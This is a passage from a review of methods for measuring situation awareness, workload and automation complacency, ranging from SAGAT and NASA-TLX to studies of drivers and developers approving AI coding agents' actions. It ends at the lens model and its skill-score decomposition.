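SAGAT can show that a person took information in, which eye tracking can't. But a wrong answer doesn't show why the person got it wrong. In the conference volume *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), Charles Billings discusses Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness is the best anyone could do with the available information, and actual awareness is what the operator has. If a display never showed a nearby aircraft, a pilot may get a question about it wrong even though she attended perfectly, and the remedy is a better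 display.

Critics of SAGAT also object that it tests memory. An operator has little reason to memorise an altitude that she can read off the display. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed by the psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues, therefore leaves the task running and the displays visible. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when she is ready. The main score is how quickly she then answers, on the theory that someone who understands the situation either knows the answer or knows where to find it. The time she takes to accept the question is a rough measure of workload.

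Both methods can disturb the task, SAGAT by interrupting it and SPAM by giving a busy operator more to do. With either method, a pilot asked about fuel may check it more often afterwards. SPAM also lets operators put off questions until they are less busy, so it may mostly test them when awareness is easy to maintain.

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found that SAGAT detected differences in situation awareness more consistently than SPAM. It found little support for concerns that SAGAT relies too much on memory or that its freezes disrupt performance, and more evidence that SPAM's questions can intrude on the task. Endsley invented SAGAT, but others have reached a similar conclusion. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, identified 38 measurement tools and found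 the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, although it noted concerns about usability. The evidence for most of the other tools was limited.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. But in Eisma and colleagues' dial experiment, eye movements predicted performance significantly better than SAGAT did. This makes sense for that task, because participants had to catch each crossing as it happened, and remembering the pointers afterwards didn't help. Eisma and colleagues found that gaze was most closely related to performance in simple tasks like this one.

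### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire about mental workload that people fill in after a task. They rate six aspects of their workload, usually from 0 to 100. For their own performance, a high rating means that they did badly. In the original version, they also choose which aspect in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload.

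| Aspect | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Own performance | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | 65 | 2 | 130 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 845 |

The weighted score is 845/15 ≈ 56. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take a plain average, as White and colleagues did, which here gives 270/6 = 45. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also left out physical demand, which would give 260/5 = 52. The same answers can produce three different scores, so it makes little sense to compare scores between studies that use different versions.

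An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If an AI system lowered this person's mental demand by 20 points but raised their frustration by 20, the plain average would still be 45.

White and colleagues found no significant difference in NASA-TLX scores with and without AI (p = 0.18), and concluded that students don't accurately perceive how much effort AI requires of them. I don't think the result supports such a strong conclusion. With only 20 students, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The students also filled in the questionnaire after the quiz, which they always took without AI, so their ratings may have reflected the quiz more than the reading.

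The questionnaire can detect large enough differences in workload. The experiment on cognitive forcing functions compared interfaces meant to make people think about an AI's plan before accepting it. Workload did not differ significantly between the interfaces (p = 0.39), but it did between the tasks (p < 0.001). The interfaces probably affected workload much less than the task did.

Self-reports may depend on whether researchers ask about a single task or about AI in general. In *Beyond Productivity* (2026), developers rated their cognitive load on everyday work tasks, and their ratings were nearly one point higher when they used generative AI. Earlier studies that asked for a general assessment had found more favourable results. The analysis controlled for task type and length, but developers may still have turned to AI when a task was unusually hard.

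NASA-TLX scores are not a good substitute for measuring performance. Matthews and colleagues list ten results from demanding tasks, including driving and watching for rare signals. People who reported a higher workload performed significantly worse in only four of them. People's ratings of their own performance were a better guide, correlating significantly with their actual performance in seven of the ten.

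### Pupils, heartbeats and brain waves

Physiological measures don't interrupt the person being studied. For example, pupils widen slightly when people think hard, and many eye trackers already record pupil size. The usual score is the size during the task minus the size during a quiet period just before it. But light affects pupils far more than thinking does. If a bright chat window opens next to a dark X-ray, the radiologist's pupils will shrink however hard she is working.

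A heart sensor records the time between beats. From this, researchers calculate heart rate and its variability, often as the root mean square of the differences between successive intervals. If four intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 40, and their root mean square is √((2,500 + 3,600 + 1,600)/3), or about 51 milliseconds. A usable recording needs many more beats. Researchers commonly treat low variability as a sign of high workload, but breathing, talking and moving also affect it.

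Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record small changes in voltage from the brain. Software then splits the signal into frequency bands. When a task gets more demanding, theta waves (4 to 8 Hz) tend to get stronger and alpha waves (8 to 13 Hz) weaker, so many researchers measure load by the ratio of theta to alpha. Schutz and colleagues calculated this ratio for every two seconds of work, using theta from the front of the head and alpha from further back.

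These signals don't respond to workload in the same way in every task. Matthews and colleagues describe four simulation studies in which making the task harder always raised people's own ratings of workload. In some cases, the harder task also lowered heart rate variability and strengthened beta waves, which are faster than alpha waves, as researchers usually expect, but in others it had the opposite effect. A change in one signal is therefore weak evidence of a change in workload, unless researchers have shown that the signal responds that way in that task.

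None of these signals identifies what a person is attending to, but researchers would still like to use them to track situation awareness without freezing the simulator. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed how such signals relate to direct tests like SAGAT, because it was unclear which ones were useful. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested EEG on 29 people and the use of near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brain on 24 people.

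### EEG studies of people using AI

The most widely discussed of these studies, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), recorded EEG from 54 people who wrote short essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another a search engine and the third no tools. Connectivity, which is how strongly the signals at different electrodes are statistically related, was strongest in people without tools and weakest in people with ChatGPT, who also had trouble quoting from their own essays. The team concluded that relying on language models may harm cognition.

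In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it and showed weaker alpha and beta connectivity, which the team described as "under-engagement".

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that Kosmyna and colleagues' study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers settle for 80%, but the study's 54 participants were too few by either standard. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance. If there were no real differences, about 50 of these would come out significant at the usual 5% level. The team corrected for multiple tests, but did not describe the correction clearly enough for anyone to judge whether it was adequate.

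Another criticism is that the team counted a connection as "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the counts don't show how strong the connections were in absolute terms. Stanković and colleagues add that by this count the ChatGPT group seemed to have more beta-band connections than the group without tools, which doesn't fit the claim that engagement fell as people got more help.

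It is also unclear how connectivity relates to effort. Kosmyna told *Scientific American* that higher connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, and could mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. In the same article, the neuroscientist Adam Green pointed out that people in the fourth session were rewriting an essay on a topic they had already covered, which may draw on different mental resources. Composing sentences is also a different activity from prompting a chatbot and reading its answers, so the groups' brain activity would probably have differed even if they had all worked equally hard.

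Studies of programming don't give a clear answer either. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) predicts a lower theta/alpha ratio when people program with AI than without it. Schutz and colleagues compared an AI agent with an AI chat assistant and found that the ratio was, if anything, higher with the agent, which did more of the work. This finding doesn't contradict the prediction, because everyone in their study used AI.

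The evidence from Schutz and colleagues is thin, however. Each person used one tool on their own project and the other on an unfamiliar codebase, so any difference between the two sessions could come from the tool or the project. When using the agent, people also spent more of their time checking the running app, and alpha waves can weaken simply because a task is more visual.

The team also lost data from five of the 16 people who came to a session. Three could not get a stable fit with the headset, a computer failure stopped a fourth, and the team excluded a fifth because of a gap in the recording. The headset also failed to record a usable signal in two of the five sessions in which people used the agent on their own project. As a result, the EEG evidence for one of the study's main claims, that people felt indifferent to the outcome even when the project was their own, comes from three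 people.

### Choosing an instrument

Researchers often combine methods of measuring attention because each has different weaknesses. For example, if a radiologist misses a tumour, eye tracking can show whether she looked at it, and questioning her straight afterwards can show whether she noticed it.

| Instrument | Question it answers | Time resolution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Where did the person look, and when? | Fractions of a second | Looking doesn't prove noticing |
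| Information logs | What did the person open? | Each click | Opening doesn't prove reading |
| Detection response task | How much capacity was left over? | A signal every 3–5 seconds, averaged over minutes | Adds a task and can clash with the main one |
| SAGAT | What did the person know when the task stopped? | One snapshot per freeze | Needs a simulator that can stop, and relies on memory |
| SPAM | How quickly could the person find or recall a fact? | One snapshot per question | Adds work and can direct attention |
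| NASA-TLX | How demanding did the task feel? | One score per task | Relies on memory, and an average can hide changes |
| Pupil size | Did mental effort change? | About a second | Light has a larger effect |
| Heart rate and its variability | Did strain change over a period of work? | Tens of seconds to minutes | Movement, breathing and talking affect it |
| EEG | Did brain activity linked to load change? | About two seconds for the theta/alpha ratio | Its meaning varies between tasks, and signals are easily lost |

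## Do people check automation less than they should?

An operator who misses an automation failure may have been complacent and checked the automation too rarely, or she may have checked as often as was sensible and happened to be looking elsewhere when it failed. Early experiments on complacency counted how many failures people missed, which can't distinguish between these explanations. Later experiments measured the checking itself, but researchers still disagree about how much checking is enough.

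### The 1993 experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which tested 40 people in two experiments. Each person used a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, participants manually kept a drifting marker on target and managed the fuel, while automation watched the engine gauges and corrected any malfunction. When the automation failed, participants had to spot the abnormal gauge and correct it themselves.

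The automation's reliability was the share of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed constant at either 56% (9 of every 16) or 88% (14 of 16). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

People caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not reliability varied.

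The second experiment shows that people missed failures because they had other things to do, not because the gauges were hard to read. The varying automation failed about as often on average as the constant automation, so the number of failures doesn't explain the difference between the groups. Changes in reliability seem to have kept people checking.

Most real automation fails much less often than this. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People doing several tasks at once often missed the failure, and were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

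*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that Parasuraman co-wrote, found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. For example, in a 2005 study by Metzger and Parasuraman, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance and reduced their workload as long as it was reliable, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than controllers working without the aid.

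### Where people were looking

The usual explanation for complacency is that people shift their attention from the automated task to the tasks they still do by hand. Metzger and Parasuraman's eye-tracking data support this. The controllers who missed the conflict had looked less at the radar display, where they could have seen it.

People probably don't miss automation failures only because they are looking elsewhere. In 1997, Duley and colleagues used the flight simulation from the 1993 experiments but placed the automated task's gauges on top of the tracking task, which people had to watch almost constantly. People still missed failures when the automation's reliability was constant.

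People can apparently pay little attention to a gauge in the middle of their view, so complacency doesn't depend only on where they look. This fits an attentional explanation but makes that explanation harder to test. If people miss failures whether or not they look away, eye movement records can't provide evidence against it. A test would need separate evidence of what people took in, such as their answers to questions about the gauges straight after a failure.

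### When it pays not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers had called people complacent without first working out how often those people should check the automation. Checking takes time and attention away from other tasks. If automation rarely fails, the best strategy may be to check it rarely, and someone who follows that strategy will miss some failures.

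Suppose a check takes 1 unit of effort and always catches a failure, and a missed failure does as much harm as losing 100 units of effort. If the chance of failure is p, skipping the check loses 100p units on average. Checking is therefore worth the effort only when 100p is greater than 1, meaning the chance of failure is above 1%.

| Chance of failure | Cost of checking all of 1,000 cases | Cost of checking none of them |
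|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

If automation fails 0.1% of the time, an operator who never checks it will miss every failure, but not checking is still the better policy if the effort of checking outweighs the harm from such rare failures. A missed failure is therefore not enough to show that someone was complacent.

When people monitor a display continuously, a low detection rate doesn't by itself show that they check it too rarely. Suppose an abnormal gauge stays abnormal for 10 seconds and, given the operator's other tasks, it's best to look at it every 30 seconds. An operator who keeps to that schedule will catch only a third of the failures. The constant-reliability group in the 1993 study also detected 33%. We can't tell whether that was too low without a record of how often those people looked and a calculation of how often they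 should have.

Whether a check is worth doing also depends on how many failures it catches. A check that catches only half of them has half the benefit, so it is worth doing only when the chance of failure is above 2%. Skipping a check that reveals very little can be sensible, even if a failure would be serious.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this reasoning to a flight simulation with one automated task, by assigning a penalty to how people divided their attention. The best strategy in the model didn't depend on how reliable the automation was, so the threshold in the example above doesn't apply to every situation. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had higher penalties for how they monitored it. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which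 the researchers took as evidence against complacency.

The objection is a good one, but it holds only if operators know roughly how likely a failure is. They usually have to learn this from experience, and an operator who has stopped checking won't find out that the automation has become less reliable. Occasional checks are therefore useful beyond the failures they catch, because they also test whether the operator's estimate of reliability is still right.

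Whether an operator checks enough also depends on whose interests are counted. Checking takes the operator's time and effort, but a failure may harm passengers or patients. If she considers only her own interests, she may check as often as is best for her and still check far too little for everyone else.

### Comparing what people opened with what they needed

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey responded to this objection in 2008 by setting a standard for checking in advance and measuring people's checking against it. Their 24 participants used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system.

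Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a later version of the task. Five subsystems control the oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in the cabin. They run by themselves until a fault occurs, such as a leaking or stuck valve. An alarm then comes on, and a decision aid displays a diagnosis. The operator chooses a repair and controls the faulty subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds it takes. She also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

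The operator can check a diagnosis against the tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Each of these stays hidden until she clicks on it, and disappears again after ten seconds. Since every fault has its own symptoms, the researchers know which readings she needs to confirm each diagnosis. Most diagnoses require two to four of them. This gives a simple measure of checking:

verification score = relevant readings opened before ordering the repair / all relevant readings

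An operator who opens three of four relevant readings scores 0.75. A score of 1 means she fully verified the diagnosis, and any lower score counts as some degree of complacency.

By this standard, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found clear evidence of complacency. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it, and most of those who did had generally checked too little to catch such an error.

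In a companion experiment the same year, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, people opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings. Those who later caught a wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who didn't. The score therefore helps predict who will catch an error, although a few people opened every relevant reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

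### Training with failures

Both AutoCAMS experiments also tested a way to increase checking. All participants heard during training that the aid could fail, but only half experienced it failing. In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, the group that had experienced failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

In the companion experiment, the failures during training were missed alarms. The aid failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told participants afterwards which faults they had missed. In the test that followed, people with this experience opened readings at 19 clicks per minute while the aid reported no problem, compared with 14 for the others.

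The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 18% of the people with this experience failed to notice before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning. The second time, the figures were 18% and 22%. For the warned group, one real failure seems to have had about the same effect as the training. These percentages are rough because they come from only 23 people.

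The training affected only the kind of checking it had targeted. People who had experienced missed alarms didn't verify the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly than the others did. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, false diagnoses in training made people verify diagnoses more, but didn't make them more watchful while the aid was silent. A training programme would therefore need to include failures of each function that people should check.

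It is less clear that people caught the missed fault because they checked more. Those who noticed the first missed fault had not checked significantly more beforehand than those who didn't. With so few people, a real difference could easily go undetected, but the training might also have made them better at recognising a fault, or quicker to believe the aid had missed one.

Training with failures can also mislead people about how often the aid fails. Someone who sees it miss two faults in ten during training may expect the same rate at work, where the true rate might be one in a thousand. She would then check too often until she learned the true rate from experience. Moray called this excessive checking scepticism, the opposite of complacency.

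### Is full verification the right standard?

The verification score has a clear standard, which is the set of readings someone needs to confirm a diagnosis. But it doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because it doesn't show that confirming the diagnosis is worth the effort.

In the companion experiment, the aid displayed 12 diagnoses during the test, and one of them was wrong. Suppose fully verifying each diagnosis takes 10 seconds and a wrong repair adds 60 seconds of manual control. Verifying all 12 would take 120 seconds and save 60, so someone who only wanted to save time in the simulation would do better to accept every diagnosis.

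Whether participants checked too little depends on whether we judge them by the stakes in the scenario or the stakes they actually faced. On a real spacecraft, a wrong repair could kill the crew, so checking would be worthwhile even if errors were extremely rare. The researchers had also warned participants to cross-check the aid. But in the study, nobody's life was at risk, and participants received €40 for completing it.

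Partial checking can also be the best policy. Suppose a diagnosis has a 3% chance of being wrong and a wrong repair loses 100 units. Opening a reading uses 1 unit and exposes a wrong diagnosis half the time. The first reading saves 0.03 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.5 units on average, which is more than it uses. If it agrees with the diagnosis, the chance of an error drops to about 1.5%, and a second reading would save only about 0.8 units, which is less than it uses. With four relevant readings, the operator should open one and stop, for a verification score of 0.25.

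Full verification is still a useful reference point because it is the same for everyone and researchers can fix it before collecting data. They can use it to compare how much checking different training methods or interfaces lead to, without knowing the ideal amount. To show that people check less than they *should*, researchers also need to state how often the automation fails and how serious the consequences are.

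### Drivers supervising partial automation

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. This requirement is an explicit standard for monitoring, and a driver who looks at a phone does not meet it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, studied drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that the drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do similar things with the system on than when driving unassisted. According to Malay Mail (2024), the 29 volunteers were distracted 30% of the time.

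*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* found that two groups of drivers became more distracted in the second part of the trial, while a third was highly distracted from the start. The researchers suggest that the third group may have driven a lot in conditions where the system works well. If so, these drivers quickly learned that it rarely needed them there, which is the kind of learning we would expect from Moray and Inagaki's argument. The danger is that they might stay as distracted on roads where the system works less well.

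A second IIHS study followed 14 people who drove a total of over 19,300 kilometres with Tesla's Autopilot. The system gave 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every five kilometres. Drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and many quickly learned the timing of the warnings. Nudging the wheel is a poor measure of attention because drivers can do it without looking up, and a system that counts nudges may simply train them to nudge.

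Design may influence how engaged drivers stay. Some systems let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, an IIHS survey of owners, found that people with such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would take their hands off the wheel. However, the survey relied on drivers' own accounts of their habits, and people who like to steer may choose cars that let them.

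This evidence may be somewhat dated. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) notes that most earlier research tested the first versions of these systems, sometimes with drivers who were new to them. Manufacturers have since changed the automation and how it monitors drivers.

### People approving the actions of AI agents

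AI coding agents write software and take actions on the user's computer, such as running commands and reading files. Many ask for permission first, and the user is supposed to check each request, sometimes hundreds in a session.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of them may be using their attention well rather than being complacent. For example, the 61% would include a developer who approves requests to read files without close review but studies every command that deletes one.

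In the survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This seems to conflict with the AutoCAMS finding that experience of failures increases checking. But hearing about an incident may be more like receiving a warning than experiencing a failure. Heavy users may also be more likely to hear about incidents and more used to clicking "approve". The survey data can't separate these explanations.

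Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users check too little, because most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too.

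In a more informative experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles Molloy and Parasuraman's finding that people were more likely to miss a single failure late in a session. However, testers who clicked through requests without reading them may have reached 50 sooner, which would explain some of the decline.

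The optimal-checking argument gives some idea of whether this was too little checking. Suppose that reading a request takes 5 seconds and that the damage from a dangerous command would take a developer 8 hours to repair. Reading requests then saves her time on average if more than one in 5,760 is that dangerous and she recognises the danger when she reads it. For a developer working on something valuable, refusing only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands looks like too little checking unless such commands are very rare. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have read less than they would have at work. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check.

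Reading a request doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in some cases because users had turned off the requests. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Users who learn that reading requests rarely reveals anything have good reason to stop reading them, even if the risk is high.

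Repeated approval is also weak evidence that someone trusts the agent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. If a system used these clicks to learn which permissions to grant in future, it could treat approvals given out of fatigue as preferences.

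Some users may be replacing one kind of checking with another. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's usage data show that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Watching the agent and stopping it when it goes wrong may catch mistakes that no single approval request would reveal. However, this is supervisory control, and people doing it in the 1993 study missed two thirds of the failures. An interruption may also come too late if the agent has already deleted files.

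## How closely does a person's judgement follow the facts, with and without automation?

In the AutoCAMS experiments, a few people opened every relevant reading but misjudged what the readings meant and accepted a wrong diagnosis. Researchers measure how well people judge by comparing their judgements with the truth over many cases, because a single correct answer may be luck. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in research on perception, is a framework for making this comparison and finding out why judgements go wrong.

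### Cues as a lens

Suppose a sonar operator on a submarine has to estimate how far away a ship is. She has three cues: how loud the ship is, how much high-pitched sound reaches her (water absorbs high frequencies more than low ones) and how fast the ship's bearing changes. Any of them can mislead her. For example, a distant ship may sound loud because it has a noisy engine.

Brunswik drew the cues as a lens between the hidden state and the judgement. Lines spread out from the true distance to the cues and meet again at the operator's estimate. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the original idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, who, unlike Brunswik, was not interested in measurement.

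A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the truth, and its utilisation is its correlation with the person's judgements. If high-pitched sound is a good guide to distance but the operator's estimates hardly vary with it, she is neglecting useful evidence. Her overall accuracy, which researchers call achievement, is the correlation between her judgements and the truth. It is 1 if her estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the true distances, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

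An early study shows that achievement is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the available evidence as well as on how well people use it. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Their median achievement was 0.47. The best weighted sum of the four most valid inkblot cues correlated only 0.48 with IQ, so better use of those cues would hardly have helped. When the psychologists could also read what the patients had said during the test, their median achievement rose to 0.64.

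### The lens model equation

Kenneth Hammond, who extended Brunswik's work from perception to judgement, introduced an equation with his colleagues in 1964 that separates these influences. It starts from two linear regressions on the same cases. One predicts the truth from the cues, and the other predicts the person's judgements from the same cues:

truth = prediction from the cues + remainder

judgement = prediction from the cues + remainder

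Now put the truth and the judgements on scales where each has a standard deviation of 1, so that their correlation equals their covariance. In a regression, the remainder is always uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with any weighted sum of them. Neither remainder can overlap with either prediction, which leaves only two sources of covariance:

achievement = covariance of the two predictions + covariance of the two remainders

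A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviations of the predictions are Re for the truth and Rs for the judgements, which are the multiple correlations of the two regressions. Those of the remainders are √(1−Re²) and √(1−Rs²). If G is the correlation between the predictions and C is the correlation between the remainders, then

achievement = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

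- Environmental predictability (Re) is how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the truth. It depends on the world and the instruments, whoever is judging. Kirlik and Strauss (2003), in *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I*, give the extreme example of a coin tossed in a locked room, where nobody outside can expect to be right more than half the time.
- Consistency (Rs) is how closely the person's judgements follow a fixed weighted sum of the cues. An operator who gives different estimates for identical readings on different days has low consistency.
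- Knowledge (G) is how well the person's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting. An operator who relies mainly on loudness when bearing is the better guide will usually have low knowledge.
- The residual correlation (C) reflects anything she gets right that the two linear models leave out. She may use a cue that the researcher didn't list, or combine the cues in a way that a weighted sum can't reproduce.

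Suppose the sonar operator has G = 0.9, Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.85 and C = 0. Her achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.61.

| What changes | Achievement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.61 |
| She becomes perfectly consistent | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 |
| She weights the cues perfectly | 1 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 |
| The cues predict distance perfectly | 0.9 × 1 × 0.85 = 0.77 |

Because the terms multiply, raising the lowest one gives the largest gain. With perfect knowledge and perfect consistency, she would reach only 0.80, the limit set by the cues. She could exceed that limit only through the residual term. If C were 0.2 in the original case, this term would add 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.53, or about 0.06.

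Hammond and his colleagues first applied the equation to an earlier study in which clinicians of varying experience had predicted the IQs of 30 patients from ten inkblot cues. The original researcher had concluded that performance didn't improve with experience. According to Dhami and Mumpower, Hammond's group found that the clinicians were about equally consistent across experience levels, but that the more experienced ones weighted the cues better. Hammond's group calculated the predictability of the task as 0.79.

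That last figure, 0.79, is probably too high. With ten cues and 30 cases, even a regression on random numbers would produce a multiple correlation of around 0.6. A standard correction lowers the figure to about 0.65, so the clinicians may have had less room for improvement than the analysis suggested.

### What a correlation leaves out

Achievement is a correlation, so it reflects only whether the operator's estimates and the true distances rise and fall together. If she overestimated every distance by exactly 20 kilometres, her achievement would still be a perfect 1. In an example from Kirlik and Strauss, two sets of estimates of the same aircraft distances both correlate perfectly with the true distances, although one set averages 11 miles and the other 80.

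Weather forecasters have a measure that does register such errors. The skill score, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy broke down into its parts in 1988, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between estimate and truth. It compares this with the error of someone who gives the true average every time:

skill score = 1 − MSE of the person / MSE of always giving the average

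A perfect judge scores 1, and someone who does no better than always giving the average scores 0. A negative score means that she does worse. Murphy showed that the score has three parts:

skill score = r² − (r − sY/sO)² − ((mean judgement − mean truth)/sO)²

Here r is the achievement, sY is the standard deviation of the judgements and sO is that of the true values. The second term is the scale error, or regression bias, and the third is the base-rate error.

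Suppose the true distances average 30 kilometres and the operator's estimates average 34 kilometres, both with a standard deviation of 10 kilometres. Her achievement is 0.61, as before.

- Her squared achievement is 0.37.
- Her scale error is (0.61 − 1)² = 0.15.
- Her base-rate error is (4/10)² = 0.16.

Her skill score is 0.37 − 0.15 − 0.16 = 0.06, so she barely does better than someone who says "30 kilometres" every time.

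Her estimates have a scale error because they vary as much as the true distances do, even though her information is imperfect. When the cues point to an extreme distance, the truth is usually closer to the average. To remove the scale error, she would have to make her estimates less extreme, reducing their standard deviation to 0.61 × 10 = 6.1 kilometres. If she did that and stopped overestimating by 4 kilometres, her skill score would rise to 0.37, without better cues or a better understanding of them. Software could make both corrections for her, as long as the errors stayed the same from one case to the next.

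### Seven components of situation awareness

Thomas Stewart combined the skill score with the lens model equation in 1990, leaving out the residual term because it is usually small. Four years later, he and Cynthia Lusk split predictability and consistency into two stages each. Kirlik and Strauss proposed using the result to measure the part of situation awareness that consists of judging an uncertain state through a display. It has seven components:

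skill score = (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5)² − 6 − 7

where the numbers stand for the components in this table, and the last column gives the remedy that each one suggests.

| Component | What it measures | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environmental predictability | How well the raw sensor data predict the truth | Better or additional sensors |
| 2. Fidelity of the information system | How much of that predictive value survives processing and display | Better processing or a better display |
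| 3. Knowledge | How well the operator weights the cues | Training in how the cues relate to the truth |
| 4. Consistency of acquisition | How reliably she reads the cues | A display that is easier to read |
| 5. Consistency of processing | How steadily she turns what she has read into a judgement | Practice, or software that combines the cues |
| 6. Regression bias | Whether her estimates are too extreme or too cautious | Training to make them less or more extreme |
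| 7. Base-rate bias | Whether her estimates are too high or too low on average | Feedback on the average error |

The sonar operator's cues had a predictability of 0.8. If the raw sensor data correlate 0.95 with distance, the fidelity of the display is 0.8/0.95 = 0.84, and a perfect display would raise her achievement from 0.61 to 0.73. A perfect sensor with the existing display would raise it only to 0.64, so the designer should work on the display. If the raw data correlated only 0.82 with distance, a perfect display would raise her achievement only to 0.63, and improving the sensor would be the better choice, unless the ocean is too noisy for a better sensor to help.

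Kirlik and Strauss relate the components to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's stages of automation. Extra sensors automate information acquisition, and software that merges or filters the data automates part of the analysis. They also relate the components to Endsley's definition of situation awareness. Reading the display corresponds to perceiving the elements of the situation, knowledge corresponds to understanding them, and a judgement about the future corresponds to projection.

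The two consistency components are harder to measure than the others because a researcher needs to know what the operator thought each reading was, as well as what the display showed, and may have to ask her. Kirlik and Strauss acknowledge that the approach also does not address memory or communication within a team.

### How accurate people are

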